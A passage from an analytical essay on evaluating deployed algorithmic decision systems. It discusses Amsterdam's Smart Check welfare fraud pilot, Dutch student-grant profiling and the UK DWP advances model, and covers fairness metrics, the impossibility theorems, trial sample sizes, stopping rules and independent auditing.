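A fair objection to this kind of analysis is that it has no natural stopping point. Six controllers with two actions each, and four ways for each action to go wrong, already give 48 unsafe actions. Asking five incentive questions about each produces 240 answers. An analyst could also keep tracing the causes of a delayed injection further back, from doctors to device makers, or from Congress to voters and eventually to the design of the US Constitution. A team with a launch date will sensibly ignore a document like that.

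A workable rule is to add a person or organisation to the threat model only if two conditions hold. First, changing what they do would reduce one of the named losses by at least a minimum the team sets in advance, say a tenth. Second, somebody who will use the analysis can influence them, or at least needs to plan for what they might do. Parties that face the same incentive should count as one. Otherwise, the rule would leave out every pain doctor in Texas and every laboratory in a race, because none of them matters much individually.

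For CMS, this rule keeps Congress in the model, because it could end the pilot's funding, and leaves out the ageing population, which CMS can't change. It also keeps the prices that Medicare pays suppliers. On the day the pilot started, CMS separately set a flat price of $127.14 per square centimetre for skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds that won't heal. Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that CMS expects this to cut spending on skin substitutes by 90% and save nearly $20 billion a year. A lower price gives suppliers less reason to sell unnecessary treatment, and no one has to review a patient's file, though too low a price could leave some patients without a product they need.

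The team should also limit the number of scenarios. If a new scenario has the same indicator and remedy as one already on the list, the team can merge them, since it would respond to both in the same way. It should also drop any scenario that no observation could support or count against. Any cut-off, such as ten scenarios, is arbitrary and will leave out something that later matters, so the team should revisit the model when an indicator moves and no scenario explains why.

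## Evaluating a system in use

The threat model for Medicare's pilot lists indicators such as the share of uncontested refusals that outside clinicians judge to be wrong. Someone has to measure these while the system is in use and patients are waiting for treatment. Most AI evaluations take place before deployment and test the model by itself, so they miss harms of this kind.

### Three levels of evaluation

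*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. A capability evaluation tests the model and its parts, including its training data and its answers to set questions. A human interaction evaluation studies people using the system, for example whether they trust it too much and whether it works equally well for different groups. A systemic impact evaluation examines effects on institutions, the economy and the environment, some of which appear only after many people have adopted the system.

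The main example is misinformation. A test of the model can measure how often it states falsehoods. Finding out whether people believe them requires an experiment with readers. Whether people then lose trust in the news depends on fact-checkers, newspapers and sharing habits, which neither the test nor the experiment covers.

The framework is for generative AI, but it carries over well to the harms in the earlier sections.

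| Harm | Testing the model | Studying people using it | Measuring wider effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's false debts | Finds them, by comparing averages with payslips | Finds that most people don't answer the letter | Finds hardship and successful appeals |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Finds the citizenship factor | Finds officials acting on unexplained scores | Finds families ruined by the repayment rules |
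| Patrol feedback loop | Misses it, because forecasts match police records | Shows whether officers follow the maps | Finds it, with victim surveys over several years |
| Divisive ranking | Misses it, because the predictions are accurate | Finds that users don't want the political posts | Finds parties and publishers changing what they post |
| Flattering chatbot | Finds it, if somebody tests for flattery | Finds users acting on bad advice | Unclear |
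| Race to skip safety tests | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it, by tracking testing times across companies |

Most published evaluations address the first of these levels. In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report that 85.6% of the safety evaluations their team found tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The count is three years old and includes only evaluations of generative AI that the team knew about. A model test is also much cheaper to run and repeat than a study of a labour market, so there is no reason to expect equal shares. But several rows of the table depend on evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact, which together made up about a seventh of the total.

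According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human AI systems*, even evaluations that involve people often take the form of adversarial testing, which assumes that the user is malicious. Such tests can miss harms that arise with users who aren't trying to break the system, such as an officer with a recovery target or a teenager who can't sleep.

### When staff count a factor twice

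Checks on a Dutch student grant show what testing the model alone can miss. Students who lived away from their parents could claim a larger grant, and the education agency, DUO, checked whether those who claimed it really lived away. From 2012 to 2023 it gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Staff used the scores to help choose whom to visit at home.

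Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report that DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit, compared students' risk scores with the visits they received. In 2014, students registered as living 0 km from their parents had an average risk score 3.7 times the overall average, but they were 8.3 times as likely as the average student to get a visit. This was probably because staff had instructions to look out for students living close to their parents, even though the score already took distance into account. An auditor who examined only the scoring formula would have underestimated the effect of distance by more than half.

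Staff can also rely too heavily on a score, or give priority to the kinds of fraud they already know. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that these are predictable habits of people under pressure, and that agencies should design pilots to measure them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, with the Dutch childcare scandal fresh in officials' minds. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find problems with a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

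Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening of applications from caseworkers. At the time, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, and an investigation could delay money that people needed.

The model used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. It also chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual inputs. An application that scored above 0.56 counted as "investigation-worthy".

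The model learned what counted as "investigation-worthy" from about 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, identifies two weaknesses in this data. The labels depended on officials' judgement, so the model could learn their prejudices. Also, more than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

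The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, and their findings did not affect the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

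The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists then changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that warranted investigation counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less if not. Cases that needed no investigation were weighted the opposite way. This weakened the link between suspicion and characteristics that were common among non-Western applicants. When they tested the new model, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants had almost disappeared. However, the gap between parents and other applicants had grown, and the city hadn't looked at parents.

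In a live pilot from June to August 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. (Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system, gives the planned dates as April to July.) The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was hardly any better at picking cases that deserved investigation. The bias had also returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were also wrongly flagged more often than others.

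Accounts differ on what the city could compare these results with. Pulitzer Center says that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely. According to the register, staff checked applications after the model had labelled them. Someone who already knows the label can't give an independent opinion, so the live comparison with caseworkers was probably weak.

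The project manager wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician responsible for social affairs in Amsterdam, told the council late that November that he was stopping the pilot. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Caseworkers, whose biases the city had measured, went back to screening applications. As of mid-2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on those biases.

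### Four ways to measure fairness

The city had to decide what an equal error would look like. Lighthouse Reports gives results for the original model under four measures.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (equal under "statistical parity") | What share of all applicants does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | What share of the flagged people needed no investigation? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
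| False positive share | What share of all applicants does the model wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of the people who needed no investigation does the model flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

A Dutch applicant could fairly complain that 40% of the model's flags on Dutch people were wrong, compared with 33% of its flags on non-Dutch people. A non-Dutch applicant with a clean file could reply that, in the same set of decisions, the model flagged 44% of non-Dutch people with clean files but only 26% of Dutch people with clean files.

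They can both be true because the two groups had different base rates, the share of applicants whose applications warranted investigation. These rates can be calculated from the table. The system wrongly flagged 13.7% of all Dutch applicants and 25.9% of those with clean files, so 53% of Dutch applicants (13.7/25.9) had clean files, and the Dutch base rate was 47%. The same calculation gives a base rate of 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

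Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, the percentage of each group wrongly flagged, to spread pointless investigations evenly across groups. The aim is reasonable, but it doesn't give honest people equal treatment. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would have flagged 34% of non-Dutch applicants with clean files, because a smaller proportion of that group had clean files.

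Three of these measures also depend on the investigator's verdict being correct. If officials judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, some of the 60% were faulted for things the same officials would have accepted from a Dutch applicant, and the model was less accurate for non-Dutch applicants than the table suggests.

### What the impossibility theorem says

Two papers proved that some of these measures conflict. Both responded to a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

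Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the first finding follows from the second. The proof rests on one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, *p* is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are right, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of real cases that the model misses. Out of 1,000 people, the model correctly flags 1,000 × *p* × (1 − FNR). Multiplying that number by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones, gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people with clean files, 1,000 × (1 − *p*), gives the FPR.

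Suppose a model finds half of the real cases in each of Amsterdam's two groups, and 60% of its flags are right in each group.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 470 | 600 |
| Right flags | 235 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 157 | 200 |
| Clean files | 530 | 400 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 50% |

If two groups have different base rates and a model's flags are equally reliable for both, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, whoever builds the model. The only exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly.

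Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores instead of yes-or-no flags. They set three conditions:

- **Calibration:** of the people in either group who receive a score of 30%, 30% turn out to be real cases, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for real cases:** people who are real cases receive the same average score in both groups.
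- **Balance for everyone else:** people who aren't real cases also receive the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the data allows perfect prediction. If the conditions hold approximately, the base rates must be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect. The proof applies whether a person or a model assigns the scores, so Amsterdam's caseworkers faced the same limit as its model.

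The theorem rules out perfect equality on every measure at once, but all the gaps can still shrink together. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorem when it writes that reducing bias under one definition will always increase it under another. Suppose a better model found 90% of the real cases in each group, with 95% of its flags right. The false positive rates would be about 4% for Dutch applicants and 7% for the others, a gap of 3 percentage points instead of 18, and the other three gaps in the table of measures would also shrink.

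Such a model would need much better information about applicants, which the city may be unable to get. Reweighting only changed how much the old cases counted, which helps explain why closing the gap in wrong flags widened the gap in false discovery rates.

Equal error rates can be a sign of a worse model. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a calculation in which Black and white defendants have the same false positive rate once the scores for Black defendants are barely better than random. A court using those scores would choose which Black defendants to detain largely by chance rather than by how dangerous they are. An evaluation should therefore report the number of people harmed in each group as well as the gap between groups.

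### Faults in the model and objections to scoring

Some of the problems in Amsterdam were ordinary engineering problems. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, as one would expect when more than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating. Suppose a model flags 60% of real cases and 20% of clean files. If half of 1,000 applications are real cases, it makes 300 right flags and 100 wrong ones, so 75% of its flags are right. If only 7% are real cases, the same model makes 42 right flags and 186 wrong ones, so 18% are right.

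Engineers could have raised the threshold in a day. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and a new threshold might not have removed it. The correction may have gone too far, the mix of applicants may have changed, or the reversal may have appeared only because the sample was small.

Other objections would apply even to a faultless model. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to stop the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, questioned whether a government may judge people by data about past behaviour at all. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

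The city took some of the council's advice, such as using fewer variables, but no bias test could have resolved these objections, which concern what a government may do to people it has no particular reason to suspect. Elected representatives should settle that question before engineers start work, but Amsterdam's city council heard about Smart Check only in the month the city had planned to launch the pilot.

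The council's argument about proportion is strong, but if the city drops the model, somebody must still decide whom to investigate. The city could avoid that choice only by investigating everyone, as it did until 2007 by visiting every applicant at home. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias the city made no systematic attempt to correct. One good reason is that a single model applies its mistakes to every applicant, while caseworkers differ from one another. But that difference doesn't make the caseworkers fair, so it is a reason to test both them and the model.

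Random selection is the obvious alternative, but the Dutch student grant suggests that it requires many more checks to find the same amount of misuse. Algorithm Audit reports that random checks found misuse in 3.6% of cases in 2014, compared with 38.9% for DUO's usual process that year. To find 100 students misusing the grant, DUO would have had to check about 260 students with its usual process and about 2,800 at random. Random checks would have spread the burden evenly, but DUO would have checked 17 times as many honest students.

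The 38.9% may overstate how well the old process worked. It reflects the choices of staff as well as the risk score, and Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that DUO had noticed "a certain bias" in the reports of its outside inspectors. If inspectors looked harder at students who already seemed suspicious, they would have found more cases, but a tenfold difference is still too large to dismiss.

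The process also discriminated by disproportionately affecting students with a non-European migration background, although none of its three factors mentioned origin. This went unnoticed for more than ten years. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million in compensation. The minister replaced the profile with random checks. An evaluation has to measure both effectiveness and discrimination, because a selection method can be effective and still discriminate.

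### A procedure for other systems

Amsterdam did more than most agencies. It tested the model without consequences, measured its caseworkers' bias and stopped when the results were bad. An agency that wanted to learn more from a similar trial could do the following:

1. **Decide whether the purpose justifies scoring people.** The agency should ask those it will score, and shouldn't guess their answers. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, in which people who didn't receive benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.
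2. **Write down the stopping rule.** This has to happen before anyone sees results.
3. **Run the model silently.** It scores applications while caseworkers carry on as usual without seeing the scores.
4. **Split live applications at random into three groups.** The model selects cases for investigation in one group, caseworkers in another, and a lottery in the third. Investigators shouldn't know which method chose a case.
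5. **Investigate some of the people nobody flagged.** Otherwise, the agency can't estimate how many real cases each method misses.
6. **Count the harm to people wrongly flagged.** This means days without money, missed rent, home visits and hours spent finding documents.
7. **Follow appeals to the end.** The agency should also have outsiders review a sample of decisions that nobody appealed, because silence is poor evidence that a decision was right.
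8. **Repeat the tests after launch.** A new threshold, work instruction or penalty can change the results as much as a new model can.

The lottery in step 4 shows the base rate, against which the other two methods can be compared. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) makes this comparison for a model that screens requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) states that the model is around three times as effective as a control group sample at identifying high-risk requests. The department also analyses how much the checks delay payments to legitimate claimants, which few agencies do.

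A multiple like this should be reported with the base rate. If 2% of requests were fraudulent, about 6% of those flagged by a model three times as good as random selection would be fraudulent. If the base rate were 20%, about 60% would be.

Amsterdam's tests did not include the count of harm in step 6. They recorded whether a flag was wrong but not what harm it did to the applicant.

### How many applications a trial needs

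Suppose the agency wants to know whether a model wrongly flags one group more often than another. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a gap that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

where *a* and *b* are the two groups' false positive shares. The 7.84 comes from the two conventions, as (1.96 + 0.84)².

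In Amsterdam's original model, the shares were 13.70% and 17.68%. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.264/0.00158, or about 1,300 people in each group and 2,600 in total. The live pilot had nearly 1,600 applications. Even if half had come from each group, the pilot would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one that had alarmed the city.

So the pilot was too small to settle the question it was set up to answer. Chance could account for some of the reversed bias, and finding no bias wouldn't have shown much either. Detecting a gap half as large would take about four times as many people. A short, cautious pilot exposes few people to a bad model, but it may also fail to show that the model is bad. This is a good reason for a long silent run, which can include thousands of applications without changing what happens to anyone.

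The student grant had a similar problem. DUO's random samples contained 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, or about 14 and 11 cases of misuse at the reported rates. Algorithm Audit found that these samples didn't adequately support using age or type of education as risk factors, though DUO had been scoring students on both for years. It also found that a larger sample might change this conclusion.

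### A stopping rule

Smart Check's team knew that the project would probably end if they couldn't correct the bias, and they had agreed to watch both fairness and effectiveness, but they seem to have had no numerical threshold for judging the results. The manager took the results as a reason to keep improving the model, while the politician considered them a scandal. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with "enormous bias".

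For a system like this one, the rule might say that the city will stop if, after 3,000 applications, any of these is true:

- The model wrongly flags more people per 1,000 applications than caseworkers do.
- The share of its flags that turn out to be right is no higher than theirs.
- The data can't rule out a gap of more than five percentage points between the groups that the city named in advance.

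The last condition requires evidence that the model is unbiased. If the trial stopped only after proof of bias, a pilot too small to detect bias would count as a success.

The rule should also limit how often the team can try again. If a biased model has a 10% chance of passing any one test, it has about a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. Each extension can look reasonable on its own, so someone outside the project team should approve it. The rule should also cover what happens after a stop. Amsterdam returned to a process it knew was biased, when random selection or reforming the caseworkers' screening might have been better.

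### Who commissions the evaluation

The organisation that benefits from a system usually also pays for its evaluation and decides whether to release the results. It can therefore withhold bad results without lying to anyone, though Robodebt officials did mislead the ombudsman who was investigating them.

The British model for advances is an example. *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, criticised the department for withholding the results of a fairness analysis and saying only that they did not "present any immediate concerns". The charity then obtained the 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that it showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. After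 a parliamentary committee criticised the department, it promised to publish such analyses, and its July 2025 assessment followed.

A disparity doesn't prove unfair treatment, since real fraud rates may differ between groups. The department also points out that an employee decides every case the model flags. But the public could judge that defence only after seeing the numbers.

AI developers face similar incentives. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. Each was scored from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave about matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Part of the gap comes from the method, because the researchers found outside sources by searching for evaluations of these topics,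 while a developer's report scored zero on any topic it left out.

Developers used to report environmental costs in some detail, so they evidently can, but such reporting fell sharply after 2023. An interviewee at one company told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The researchers interviewed only ten people, but this is roughly what one would expect when most of the harm falls on people outside the company.

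A regulator or legislature can partly remedy this by choosing the evaluator, paying for the evaluation from a separate budget, and setting the publication date before the work starts. The agency can still comment on the report but can't block it.

### What outside auditors need

Independence is of little use without access. Depending on the system, an auditor needs:

- the model, its threshold and the versions the agency rejected
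- the outcome of each case, including a sample of people nobody flagged
- information about the groups that people belong to
- the instructions and targets given to staff
- records of appeals, delays and repayments

Privacy law makes the second and third items difficult. Amsterdam gave reporters the model and its code almost immediately, but it could not legally share records of individual applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the workaround, in which the reporters wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city sent back totals. This let outsiders check the results for eight demographic groupings at each stage of the project.

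The arrangement depended on trust, since the city could have invented the numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, but the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. A safer version would have a court of auditors or a statistics office run the code.

Data about ethnicity is often missing. When Algorithm Audit reported on the student grant in February 2024, it could not yet measure bias by migration background because the national statistics office hadn't supplied the figures. Holstege and colleagues later tested a tool that works without such data. It sorts people into clusters and identifies those with unusually high rates of flags. In records of more than 250,000 students, the cluster with the most bias contained many vocational students who lived near their parents, and official totals confirmed that students with a non-European background were overrepresented there.

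The tool helps auditors decide where to look, but it couldn't have established discrimination by itself. The profile gave extra points to vocational students living near their parents, so a cluster of them with many flags was to be expected. The auditors still needed totals from the statistics office to learn who those students were. Public agencies can sometimes request such totals but private companies can't, so a bank's fraud model is harder to audit than a government's.

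Agencies also argue that openness would help fraudsters. That is a fair reason to keep exact inputs and weights confidential, but it hardly applies to error rates by group. In August 2026 the IMA, a British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, reported on its inquiry into the advances model. Its staff saw classified information during a visit and left assured that nationality, or anything similar, is not a risk factor in the model, but it could publish only that general assurance (IMA, 2026). This is better than no inspection, but a model can disadvantage some groups without using nationality, as DUO's profile did.

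### Effects that no trial can isolate

Like the experiments with social media feeds, a trial of a fraud model misses any effect that reaches all the groups it compares.

If a city announces that software will screen welfare applicants for fraud, some people who are entitled to welfare may not apply. A trial that compares groups of applicants would miss this effect, because these people never enter the trial and the announcement discourages people in every group equally. A country could measure the effect by introducing the system in some cities earlier than in others and comparing the number of applications. This method wouldn't work for measuring effects on trust in the national government, because people in every city read the same news.

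Effects can also come from many organisations making the same choice. Suppose ten agencies and banks each use a different fraud model, and each model wrongly flags 5% of honest people. If the errors are independent, only about 1% of honest people are wrongly flagged by three or more organisations. If all ten buy the same model and feed it the same data, they all wrongly flag the same 5%. A trial at any one organisation would show a 5% error rate in both cases. To detect the difference, someone would have to link records across organisations, which privacy law restricts for good reasons.

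Researchers cannot run a controlled trial of a race between AI developers, because there is no second set of leading companies to compare with the first. They can track how long companies test their models before release, how often they postpone launches, and whether either changes after a rival's announcement. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using forecasts and comparisons with earlier technologies to assess effects that nobody can measure in advance. Such evidence is weaker than the results of a trial, and people with a stake in the answer will find it easier to dispute.
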